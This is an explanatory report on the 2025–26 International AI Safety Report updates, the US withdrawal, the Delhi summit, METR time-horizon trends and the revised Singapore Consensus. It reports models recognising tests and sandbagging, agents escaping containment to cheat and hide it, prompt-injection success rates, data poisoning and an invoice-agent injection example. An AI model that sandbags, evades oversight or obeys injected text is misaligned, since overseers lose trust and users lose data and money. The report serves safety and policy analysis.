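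The October edition's main figures on capabilities came from Epoch AI and METR, independent research groups that track and test AI models, and from Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. They also included results, reported in *Nature*, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 | Origin of the figure |
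|---|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad problems | Inconsistent performance on such problems | Five of six solved, a gold-medal score (July) | The developers, through *Nature* |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in over 100 subjects | Under 5%, models of early 2024 | About 26% (August) | Scale AI |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | About 40%, late 2024 | Over 60% | Epoch AI |
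| Length of software task that AI completes half the time | 18 minutes, a year earlier | Over two hours | METR |

The last row measures tasks by how long they take a skilled human, not by how long the AI runs. The opinion piece has a different starting point, about 40 minutes in January 2025, but both versions imply that the length doubled roughly every four months.

Both updates put an asterisk on some references to warn readers about evidence from industry. They mark anything that an AI company published and any preprint with at least half its authors at for-profit AI companies. This leaves a good deal of industry evidence unmarked, including journal papers by company staff and the Olympiad results, for which the reference is a *Nature* news story.

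The scores also need some discounting. The October edition cites an analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse titled "About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/Biology Answers Are Likely Wrong". Industry researchers found signs that models had memorised some SWE-bench Verified problems in training. On a programming test designed to avoid this, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones when it had no outside tools.

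Results were even lower on tests that more closely resembled real work. The best agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) completed 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated small software firm and fewer than 40% of tasks in simulated customer service. The best model succeeded 12% of the time at open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip.

Field evidence was more limited and mixed. About half of the professional developers in a large survey used AI tools daily. In experiments at several big companies, programmers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. In another study, 16 experienced programmers working on large projects they knew well took 19% longer with AI. Bengio and colleagues found little effect on overall employment or wages.

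These figures describe late 2025. As of December 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

### Biological weapons and the decision to add safeguards

AI systems could soon help people develop biological weapons, according to preliminary tests that Bengio and colleagues called limited and contested. In the most striking test, language models solved practical problems with virus experiments better than 94% of the specialists who took it. Most of the researchers who wrote the test worked outside the AI companies. Other evidence came from the companies' own safety reports, and many studies had been neither peer reviewed nor independently replicated.

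Answering laboratory questions well is not enough to build a weapon. The models helped more with some stages of weapons development than with others, and experts disagreed about whether that help would make much difference to a realistic attacker. Bengio and colleagues saw one practical barrier weakening. Automated laboratories that accept orders over the internet had cut some experiments from months to hours, so a person might need less hands-on laboratory skill. But nobody had field evidence that AI had brought anyone closer to an attack.

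Three companies nevertheless added safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. Anthropic could neither establish nor rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for dangerous knowledge, so it applied stricter protections against theft and misuse. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent because it could not rule out that they would help novices create biological weapons. Google DeepMind made a slightly stronger finding, that the technical knowledge of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was enough to count as an early warning sign, and added safeguards on that basis.

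These decisions are a practical answer to the evidence dilemma that the January report described. The companies had decided in advance what they would do at a given level of risk. They treated unclear test results as a reason to act, whereas a regulator that had to prove danger first would have had to wait.

All of this rests on company reports. Each company set its own threshold and decided whether its model might have reached it, and no other company's framework required it to decide the same way next time. Still, the decisions are better evidence than a statement of concern, since extra security costs money and restrictions annoy legitimate customers, including biologists.

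### Cyberattacks and models that recognise a test

The evidence on cyberattacks was stronger, because some of it came from actual use. AI companies reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using their models to analyse known weaknesses and write code for hacking tools. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported that malicious language models were making it easier for offenders to get started.

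Independent tests supported the same conclusion. In a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, AI found 77% of the flaws the organisers planted in 54 million lines of code, and patched 61%. Bengio and colleagues also cited a study in which leading models' success rate at exploiting real software weaknesses on the first attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30% within 2025. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that AI would almost certainly make attacks more effective by 2027.

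Bengio and colleagues did not say whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. An attacker needs only one serious flaw, while a defender has to find them all, but an attack usually takes several steps and defenders can catch it at any step. Bengio and colleagues saw people working with AI as the main near-term threat, because AI systems still could not reliably carry out a full attack without human guidance.

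That assessment soon became outdated. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that the US government had asked Anthropic to restrict access to two new models because of their cyber capabilities. The government later had OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model.

The October findings on monitoring affect all the others. A few studies had found that some models could tell when they were being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and behaved differently as a result. Some misled the testers, for example by performing worse than they could. If a model did this in a test for biological or cyber skills, the developer might conclude that it lacked a dangerous capability and release it with too few safeguards.

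The evidence came mostly from laboratories, and much of it from companies, including OpenAI's own report on GPT-5. Other company research found that such behaviour was not yet sophisticated enough to do harm in real use. Supervisors got some help from reading a model's written reasoning, but experiments showed that this reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Bengio and colleagues left open how much any of this mattered outside the laboratory.

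In September 2026, within a year of the updates, their chair, Yoshua Bengio, told the UN Security Council about real incidents in which leading companies' agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, launched cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

### How well the safeguards worked

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, turned from risks to defences. They arranged the defences in layers, as the Singapore Consensus had done, but divided them differently, into training, deployment, monitoring after release, and society's ability to absorb harm. They left the last of these for the full report. They also cited the Singapore Consensus on how little was known about safeguards in real use. The two projects share sources and a leading author, so the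 overlap is weak evidence that two groups reached the same view independently.

Developers had become somewhat better at training models to resist manipulation. But according to company reports on major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, prompt injection, meaning inputs written to get around a model's safeguards, still succeeded about half the time when attackers could make ten attempts. This rate had been falling slightly.

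Repeated attempts greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a safeguard has a 93% chance of stopping each attack, independently of the others. The probability that it stops ten in a row is 0.93 to the power of ten, or about 48%, so at least one attack succeeds slightly more than half the time. With a hundred attempts, success is nearly certain. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so this calculation underestimates their chances.

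Layered safeguards rely on the layers being independent, but attackers can also undo that independence. Company research cited in the November edition found that a sophisticated attacker could defeat several layers by designing an attack to break each one.

Other protections had weaknesses too. Researchers found that a few hundred malicious documents in a model's training data could be enough to plant unwanted behaviour, regardless of the model's size. Tests showed that people could remove or forge the hidden marks that identify AI-generated content, often with simple editing.

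Open-weight models were the hardest to protect against misuse. They were less than a year behind the best closed models, and their safeguards were still easy to remove. Modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The most promising remedy was to remove dangerous subjects from the data before training. In experiments, this seemed to work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. But a model that knows less about breaking into computers may also be worse at ordinary programming.

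### More companies with safety frameworks

The most encouraging figure in the November update was the number of companies that had published a frontier AI safety framework, which had more than doubled during 2025 to twelve. In these documents, a developer describes how it will test its most capable models and what it will do if they turn out to be dangerous. Anyone can check the count against the published frameworks, but it measures only what the companies promised.

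Evidence on whether companies keep such promises was less encouraging. One study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights from theft. Many frameworks also left unclear how much risk was acceptable, or how a given capability would lead to harm. An OECD analysis of 20 organisations that had reported on their practices found that few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their controls worked in the real world.

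The twelve companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. None is Chinese, which is a serious gap in a report meant to give rival countries a common account, and Bengio and colleagues did not comment on it. The November edition does list China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, alongside the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as an early official attempt to set expectations for developers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI also have a risk management framework, whose second version appeared in July 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). But a research institute's framework does not commit the Chinese companies that release models.

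### What a short edition gains and loses

The updates were faster than the January report. The October edition drew on research from as late as September 2025, so some of its evidence was only weeks old, whereas the January report was published almost eight weeks after its text was final. The updates could also appear without waiting for a summit.

The loss of review is harder to measure. Both updates had the same 23 senior advisers, but 18 people wrote the first and 13 the second. The PR Newswire press releases *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) and *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) mention more than 100 experts and the backing of over 30 countries and organisations, but those figures describe the report as a whole. The October update acknowledges five outsiders by name for comments and support, and the November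 update acknowledges three. Neither lists company reviewers, although the January report did.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) names four Australian civil society and industry groups as contributors. These groups do not appear in the updates themselves, so the consultation may have been wider than the acknowledgements suggest.

Both updates show small signs of haste. A summary box in the October edition has a garbled sentence on whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, one of the document's main questions. The November highlights give the failure rate for "safeguards" in general. The figure comes from prompt injection alone, but this is explained only in the main text, and many officials will read only the highlights.

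The loss of breadth is clearer. Each update cites around 170 sources, while the next full edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by a British think tank. For the October update, the writers chose subjects where they saw significant change. They included AI companions, apps that simulate a personal relationship, but did not review privacy, copyright or environmental impact, which the January report had covered. A policymaker who relied on the update could not tell whether those areas were unchanged or had not been examined. Because the material was split between two updates, the findings on risk also came out six weeks before those on safeguards.

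These sacrifices were reasonable for readers who already had the January report. The updates are less useful on their own, and they did little to establish how much experts agreed about the most serious risks, including loss of control.

No third Key Update seems to have appeared by December 2026. The Australian department's page on the *Second key update* (2025), revised in June 2026, lists only two. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a paper from November, still cites the full report of February 2026, accessed in late October. Neither source rules out a later update. If there was none, policymakers have waited ten months for a newer edition, longer than the gap that led Bengio's team to start publishing updates in 2025.

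## The second report and the American refusal, February 2026

The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the next summit in the series opened in New Delhi. More than 30 people wrote it, using evidence published before December 2025. It was the first edition the United States did not back.

### A narrower scope

The 2025 edition covered almost every concern about general-purpose AI. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and no longer covers bias, environmental impacts, privacy or copyright.

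The second report gives several reasons for narrowing its scope to frontier risks. Scientists know least about the frontier, so the evidence dilemma is worst there and a careful review can add the most. The declaration that governments signed at Bletchley in 2023 also singled out frontier risks, although it recognised fairness and privacy too. Finally, a new UN scientific panel could take on the broader concerns. Yoshua Bengio, the chair, writes in his foreword that the change followed "extensive consultation", but he does not say who asked for it.

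These reasons don't fully explain the choice of subjects. The second report has sections on two systemic risks. One covers labour markets, as the 2025 edition did, and the other, which is new, covers human autonomy, including companion apps. It is hard to see why companion apps count as a frontier subject and copyright does not. The report dropped the 2025 edition's sections on two other systemic risks, the concentration of AI research in a few countries and the dependence on a handful of suppliers. These subjects matter most to countries that import their AI, many of which were about to meet in Delhi.

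The forewords show what the two governments closest to the project wanted from it. A British and a French minister wrote the 2025 foreword together. This time Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, wrote separate ones. Narayan presented a shared understanding of AI as a way to build trust and speed up adoption, and did not use the word "risk". Vaishnaw was more specific. He mentioned thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises a certain safeguard if a model reaches a certain capability, and called the world's risk-management frameworks immature. He also tied safety to fair access to data and computing power, and wrote that the edition reviewed the "concentration of power", although it has no section on that.

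### What the writers found

The two Key Updates of 2025 had already covered most of the evidence on biological weapons, cyberattacks and safeguards. The full edition added more on how people use AI. At least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. The models also did worse on questions about some of the places where fewer people used them. In one study, they correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia.

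Bengio and colleagues still found no effect of AI on overall employment, but they found signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. Experiments showed that AI-generated text could change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written text. Such manipulation had also happened outside the laboratory, though it was not widespread.

The finding with the most serious implications is that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. In October 2025, the evidence that models could recognise a test came from a few studies. Four months later, Bengio and colleagues listed the finding among the main developments of the year. They also stated that current systems lack the capabilities needed for a loss of control, but that judgement is less certain because it relies partly on tests.

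The November update listed twelve companies with frontier safety frameworks, none of them Chinese. China Daily, a state newspaper, pointed out that the full edition also covers voluntary commitments that an industry alliance coordinated among 17 Chinese companies. But the 18 industry reviewers include no Chinese company, although Zhipu had reviewed the 2025 edition.

### Scenarios and forecasts for 2030

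The International AI Safety Report told policymakers in 2025 that future progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. For the 2026 edition, the OECD turned that range into four scenarios for 2030, each with a historical precedent.

| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
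| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants, with limited ability to learn new skills | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD considered all four scenarios plausible and gave no probabilities. A finance ministry could use them to check whether a plan would work in each case, but not to decide how much to spend on preparing for the last one.

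In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies and collects expert predictions, experts expected AI to use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030. In a separate pilot study, specialists in forecasting AI gave a median probability of 20% that the AI progress of 2018 to 2024 would soon be repeated in just two years. The median among "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction, was 8%. Neither group treated a sudden acceleration as negligible, and these figures show their disagreement more precisely than "some experts" and "others" would.

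The same chapter has an error, or at least an unexplained discrepancy. Its summary gives growth of up to 125-fold by 2030 in the computing power used for the largest training runs, while the main text gives about 3,000-fold if the current trend holds. At the stated rate of fivefold growth a year, the first figure corresponds to three years of growth and the second to five.

### What the United States declined

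When the report came out, Bengio confirmed in an interview that the United States had declined to sign the final version, though he said it had given feedback on earlier ones. The Department of Commerce, which had supplied the American panel member, did not respond to a request for comment.

"Sign" is a loose word here, because no government signs the report. In practice, the United States withheld its name from the list of nominating governments at the front.

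No other government left. The January 2025 edition lists 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The 2026 edition lists the same three organisations and 29 of those countries, including China and close American allies such as Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom.

The United States seems to have decided late. An American official was still on the panel's membership list in July 2025, and the second Key Update, published on 25 November, still put the number of countries at 30. Unless Bengio's team was slow to correct the number, the United States dropped out in the ten weeks before the report came out.

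The publicity made this easy to miss. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) mentions nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations". That is correct, since 29 countries and three organisations make 32, but it sounds almost the same as the previous year's description.

### Why it may have refused

The American government gave no public reason, so every explanation relies on circumstantial evidence.

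The US government may have disliked something in the text. Its officials had commented on drafts, and the writers were free to reject their comments. But nobody has published an American objection to a particular finding, and the new edition should have been easier for this administration to accept than the old one. It made no policy recommendations and no longer covered bias or the environment, which are close to the subjects that reportedly turned the administration against the Paris statement.

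A second possibility is that the United States refused to back the report as part of a general withdrawal from international bodies. It left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, just before the report came out. But less than three weeks after the report, it signed the declaration of the Delhi summit, along with China and more than 80 other countries, so the administration was not refusing all multilateral texts on AI.

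The administration most likely did not want its name on a document about AI safety. Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead. The administration accepted the Delhi declaration but refused the report, and obligations do not explain the difference because neither document imposed any. The main difference was the subject, since the declaration was chiefly about spreading AI's benefits and the report is about its dangers. This is an inference, and officials may have had several motives or a more trivial one. Neglect is unlikely, though, because someone in the government commented on the drafts.

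### What the refusal cost

The American refusal did little harm to the report's science, because its writers had already received American comments. Panel members had never endorsed any policy, so the United States had no commitment to withdraw.

Americans outside the government also continued to take part. At least nine of the 24 senior advisers work at American institutions, including the economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who is known for his scepticism about claims that superhuman AI is imminent. The writers include researchers from Stanford, Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which know more about the most capable models than any panel member does, reviewed the draft.

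The political loss was greater. Panel members are supposed to spread the findings in their own governments, and no one now had that task in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. American states, which were writing their own AI laws, could still use the report, but they do not conduct foreign policy. A Chinese or American diplomat could still cite the 2025 edition as an account of AI's risks that both governments had helped to commission and had supplied an expert for, but could not say the same of the 2026 edition.

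Bengio said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". Governments no longer agreed on the value of the exercise, but American scientists and companies seem to have thought as well of it as before, judging by the published names.

### The Delhi summit

The AI Impact Summit took place in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February. It was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Narayan had promised in his foreword that the organisers would "showcase" the report there, and according to the press release, its findings would inform the discussions. Vaishnaw's foreword gave the report a sponsor in the host government, much as the French minister's had before Paris. None of this required the leaders to take a position on the report's findings.

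The summit's declaration has seven pillars, or "chakras", under a Sanskrit motto that ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) translates as "welfare for all, happiness for all". The pillars include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment, skills, and secure and trusted systems, according to *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026). The signatories called secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits".

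That sentence presents safety as a condition for adoption, as Narayan had. Bengio and colleagues make the same point in their summary, warning that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption, but the point is secondary for them, and most of their text is about the harm itself. A government could accept the sentence from Delhi without believing that AI might help anyone build a weapon.

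According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), the signatories made no concrete commitments but highlighted several voluntary initiatives, including one to pool research capabilities across borders. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), a newsletter article on the summit, welcomed a decisive shift away from "theoretical hazards". Several of the risks were no longer theoretical by then. Two weeks earlier, Bengio and colleagues had described criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real cyberattacks, and the spread of AI-generated sexual imagery.

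On the closing weekend, the signatories were 86 countries and two international organisations, which many newspapers reported as 88 countries. Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site, later gave the total as 91. The list that NewsX (2026) published includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Saudi Arabia, which had not signed in Paris, as well as China, Russia and the European Union.

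Britain's signature is a little hard to reconcile with its complaint that the Paris statement lacked practical clarity, since a declaration without commitments can hardly have been clearer. The American change of position is easier to explain. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) interprets the American signature as part of a turn towards voluntary safety measures and faster innovation. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the American delegation, told the summit that the administration rejected global governance of AI, but the United States could still sign because the declaration did not create any.

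Whether a government signs a summit declaration is a poor guide to its support for the scientific process. The United States refused to sign in Paris but stayed on the panel, then left the panel before signing in Delhi.

### How quickly the figures aged

Bengio and colleagues reported near the top of the new edition that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They used this figure, which comes from the research group METR, to show how fast AI was improving.

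METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Agents do worse on longer tasks, so the 80% horizon is always shorter.

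Bengio and colleagues use "reliably" to mean 80% of the time. For a 50% success rate, they give a horizon of just over two hours. The 80% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. If that continued, agents would complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030, but they considered it just as plausible that progress would stall, slow down or accelerate.

METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported in November 2026 that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success. This is about a twelvefold increase over the report's comparable figure of two hours. Using the half-hour figure instead would wrongly suggest a 54-fold increase. The increase also took longer than the nine months between the two publications, because the two-hour figure matches METR's estimate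 for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

| Month | Longest 50% horizon of a public model | What doubling every seven months from August 2025 would give |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | About 5 hours | About 3½ hours |
| February 2026 | About 12 hours | About 4 hours |
| November 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on harder tasks | About 10 hours |

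The two figures in the middle come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The report's two-hour figure was out of date on the day it appeared, because METR had published the five-hour estimate, for Claude Opus 4.5, on 19 December, after the writers' cut-off date. On 20 February, as the Delhi summit was ending, METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about six times the report's figure.

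These estimates are imprecise. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the newest models, so the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, and METR warned that anything above 16 hours was unreliable. The November assessment uses new, harder tasks, so its 27 hours and February's 12 aren't directly comparable. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but decided by March that this was much too low. The January prediction turned out to be close to November's figure, which was measured on the harder tasks. METR estimates that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, about twice as fast as the trend in the report.

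Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The improvement that Bengio and colleagues highlighted, from under 10 minutes to 30, falls in the range where difficulty barely changes, so the later rise from 2 hours to 27 is stronger evidence of progress.

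Projecting to 2030 requires the 80% horizon, which has to be estimated from the 50% horizon. In the report's figures, the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon. If that ratio still held in November 2026, agents could do tasks of about five hours at an 80% success rate, and the report's milestone of several hours would have arrived early. Tasks of three working days would follow by the middle of 2027 at METR's current pace, or by early 2028 at the report's slower pace. But the ratio may have grown. Wikiwand, a copy of Wikipedia, gives METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 as 14½ hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%. At that ratio, the November figure would be only about two hours.

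Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks that all such figures exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. For September 2026, he puts the 80% horizon implied by benchmarks at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes. That estimate is also lower than the half hour that Bengio and colleagues reported seven months before. The comparison is rough, because he extrapolated the benchmark figure from other test scores, and because some real requests are vague or impossible, which lowers the success rate at any task length. METR's researchers have also found that models are improving at tasks that are hard to score.

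Still, Naam's numbers support Bengio and colleagues' own warning that METR's tasks lack the "messy" features of real work, such as incomplete information, and that test results often overstate practical usefulness. That warning has held up much better than the half-hour figure, but a minister who reads only the page of key developments will see the figure without the warning.

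## The second Singapore exchange and the UN panel's first report, May to July 2026

The United States had dropped its backing for the International AI Safety Report by February 2026, but American researchers and companies kept meeting their Chinese counterparts. They gathered again in Singapore in May and published a revised Singapore Consensus in July. That same month, a new panel created by the UN General Assembly released its first report, which gave governments a second general account of AI's risks.

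### The meeting and who attended

The second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety took place on 18 and 19 May 2026. In the revised Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) count more than 100 participants from 13 countries, two countries more than the year before. The Singaporean regulator IMDA convened both meetings. On its event page, *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, it explained why the Consensus needed updating, citing the International AI Safety Report of February and pointing to the expected spread of AI agents and to growing misuse.

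Singapore was open about its commercial interest. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) told participants that her country could not outspend the biggest investors in AI and would compete on trust, with safety as "a vital aspect of our value proposition". She also worried about depending on foreign systems that Singapore could not fully inspect, and welcomed offers to fund the research the Consensus would prioritise.

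The drafting worked much as in 2025, and the organisers again describe no vote. The list of names, however, changed a good deal.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee members at Chinese institutions | 2 of 8 | 5 of 14 |
| People at Chinese institutions | 15, eight of them at Tsinghua | 22, three of them at Tsinghua |
| Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
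| Leading Western developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | The same without xAI |
| US federal bodies | None | None |

The addition of Chinese companies fills the most serious gap in the 2025 list. Alibaba matters most because it develops the open-weight Qwen models, and the revised text devotes far more attention to open-weight models than the first one did. But each company sent only one person, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, which also release prominent open-weight models, are missing.

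Chinese institutions also played a larger part in the writing. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, provided one of the three lead writers and part of the secretariat. Two participants came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry.

The list included staff from the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes, the EU's AI Office and India's technology ministry. As in 2025, nobody from the American government was on it.

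### What changed in the Consensus

The 2025 edition divided safety research into development, risk assessment and control. The new edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which is research on helping society notice, withstand and recover from harm that nobody prevented. Some of this material appeared under "control" in the 2025 edition, which discussed incident records and the tracking of AI systems. The contributors also added new subjects, such as measuring how much AI developers use their own unreleased models to automate research and safety checks.

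They justify the fourth area by citing the growth in harm. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, estimated that realistic AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse increased by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. The percentage is that large mostly because there were very few such videos in 2024. A figure from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, gives a better idea of scale. In 11 countries, 1.2 million children reported that someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes within the past year.

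The contributors believe that existing methods could have prevented some recent incidents, and that companies did not use them because they had too little market incentive. This complicates the argument above, because although more research on resilience would help the victims of such failures, rules or penalties might prevent more failures. The Consensus excludes AI policy, but it does propose studying why companies fail to apply known safeguards.

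The clearest improvement is a new chapter that sorts the research into seven policy areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. Under each, the contributors explain what is at stake and name the research they consider most urgent. An official responsible for biosecurity, for example, can find "uplift studies" (experiments that compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without AI) and research on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

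This chapter makes some choices about research priorities, which the 2025 edition mostly avoided. On child safety, the contributors consider the science fairly mature and think the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. A funder could conclude that money for new detection methods would do more good elsewhere. But the contributors do not rank the seven areas against each other, and they concede in their conclusion that not all of them agree on how to prioritise the research.

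**Open-weight models** receive more attention because of what the best closed models can now do. Several developers can no longer rule out that their closed models would give serious help with a biological attack or a cyberattack. The contributors estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. If this pattern continues, anyone will soon be able to download models with similar capabilities and remove their safeguards.

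The most promising defence is still to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In one experiment, a model trained without texts on biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to later retraining on them as models whose developers added safeguards after training. Methods for making a finished model "unlearn" a subject withstand only several hundred steps of retraining. Developers rarely test what an open-weight model could do if someone retrained it for harm.

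Evidence on **misuse** varies the most in strength. In one documented incident, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude models in 2025 to automate most of a series of cyberattacks. The contributors also write that new models raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gives a consistent example: Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in Firefox in 2025, and 423 in April 2026, when it was using advanced models to look for them. The increase shows what attackers could do with such a model, but it doesn't show that misuse has grown, because Mozilla was defending its own product.

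On biology, the contributors warn that AI could make a major attack possible "within months or years". This warning is much stronger than anything in the two Key Updates of 2025. The contributors support it mainly with the developers' statements, which do not show that the risk exists, and with the likely release of similar open-weight models.

Evaluation awareness has become a practical problem for testers. Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for deception, examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The model often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of how the model would behave in real use. The contributors suggest removing cues that reveal a test, watching for suspicious behaviour during testing, and giving outside testers deeper access, but don't present any of these as a proven remedy.

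They connect this to the growing use of AI to supervise other AI inside the leading companies. People may struggle to check this supervision, and nobody has established that the supervising models are trustworthy. A supervisor built from the same kind of model may also share the weaknesses of the system it monitors, which would undermine defence in depth.

### Ten principles for AI agents

The main text lists research that still needs to be done. A companion report, published with it, sets out ten principles covering what companies can do now to manage AI agents.

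| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent has only the access that its current task needs |
| Traceable identity | Others can tell which agent acted, and on whose authority |
| Auditability | Records allow investigators to reconstruct what the agent did |
| Validated deployment | Tests match the agent's autonomy and the sensitivity of its work |
| Adversarial resilience | The agent withstands attacks, including through its tools |
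| Multi-agent stability | Errors do not spread and grow as agents interact |
| Runtime assurance | Checks during use detect and contain unauthorised behaviour |
| Interruptibility | People can stop the agent, and it cannot prevent them |
| Legibility | People can follow how the agent reached a decision |
| Human oversight | A person approves risky or irreversible steps |

The paper draws these principles from company documents, academic research and official guidance. Where several sources independently recommended the same principle, it treats this as a sign of convergence. That is good evidence of what organisations recommend but weaker evidence of what works, and the paper describes its findings as exploratory.

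The convergence is strongest on least privilege. Singapore's framework for agents requires it, China's industry ministry tells companies not to give agents administrator rights, and the American standards body NIST proposes graded levels of trust. The writers also found the principle in the practices of American and Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Tencent, which sent nobody to the meeting. The principle was easy to agree on because computer engineers have applied it to ordinary software for decades and a company that follows it mainly protects itself.

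Multi-agent stability is much less settled. Agents that are safe individually can still cause harm together, and testing for this may require two competitors to connect products whose workings they want to keep secret.

### An example: an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, compares each with an order and prepares a bank transfer. An attacker hides text in one invoice instructing the agent to send the company's customer list to an outside address and to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's.

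If the agent works under the accountant's own login, it can do everything she can, and so can an attacker who tricks it. Under least privilege, the agent can open only the invoice mailbox and the list of current orders, so it can't open the customer list. It gains permission to prepare a transfer when an invoice matches an order, and loses it when the transfer is ready. Changing bank details is not part of the task, so the agent has to stop and ask a person.

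The company should also run the agent in a closed environment that limits which files it can change and which outside addresses it can contact. Anthropic argues that neither limit works without the other. An agent with unrestricted network access could leak sensitive files, and one that can alter system files could remove the limits on its network access.

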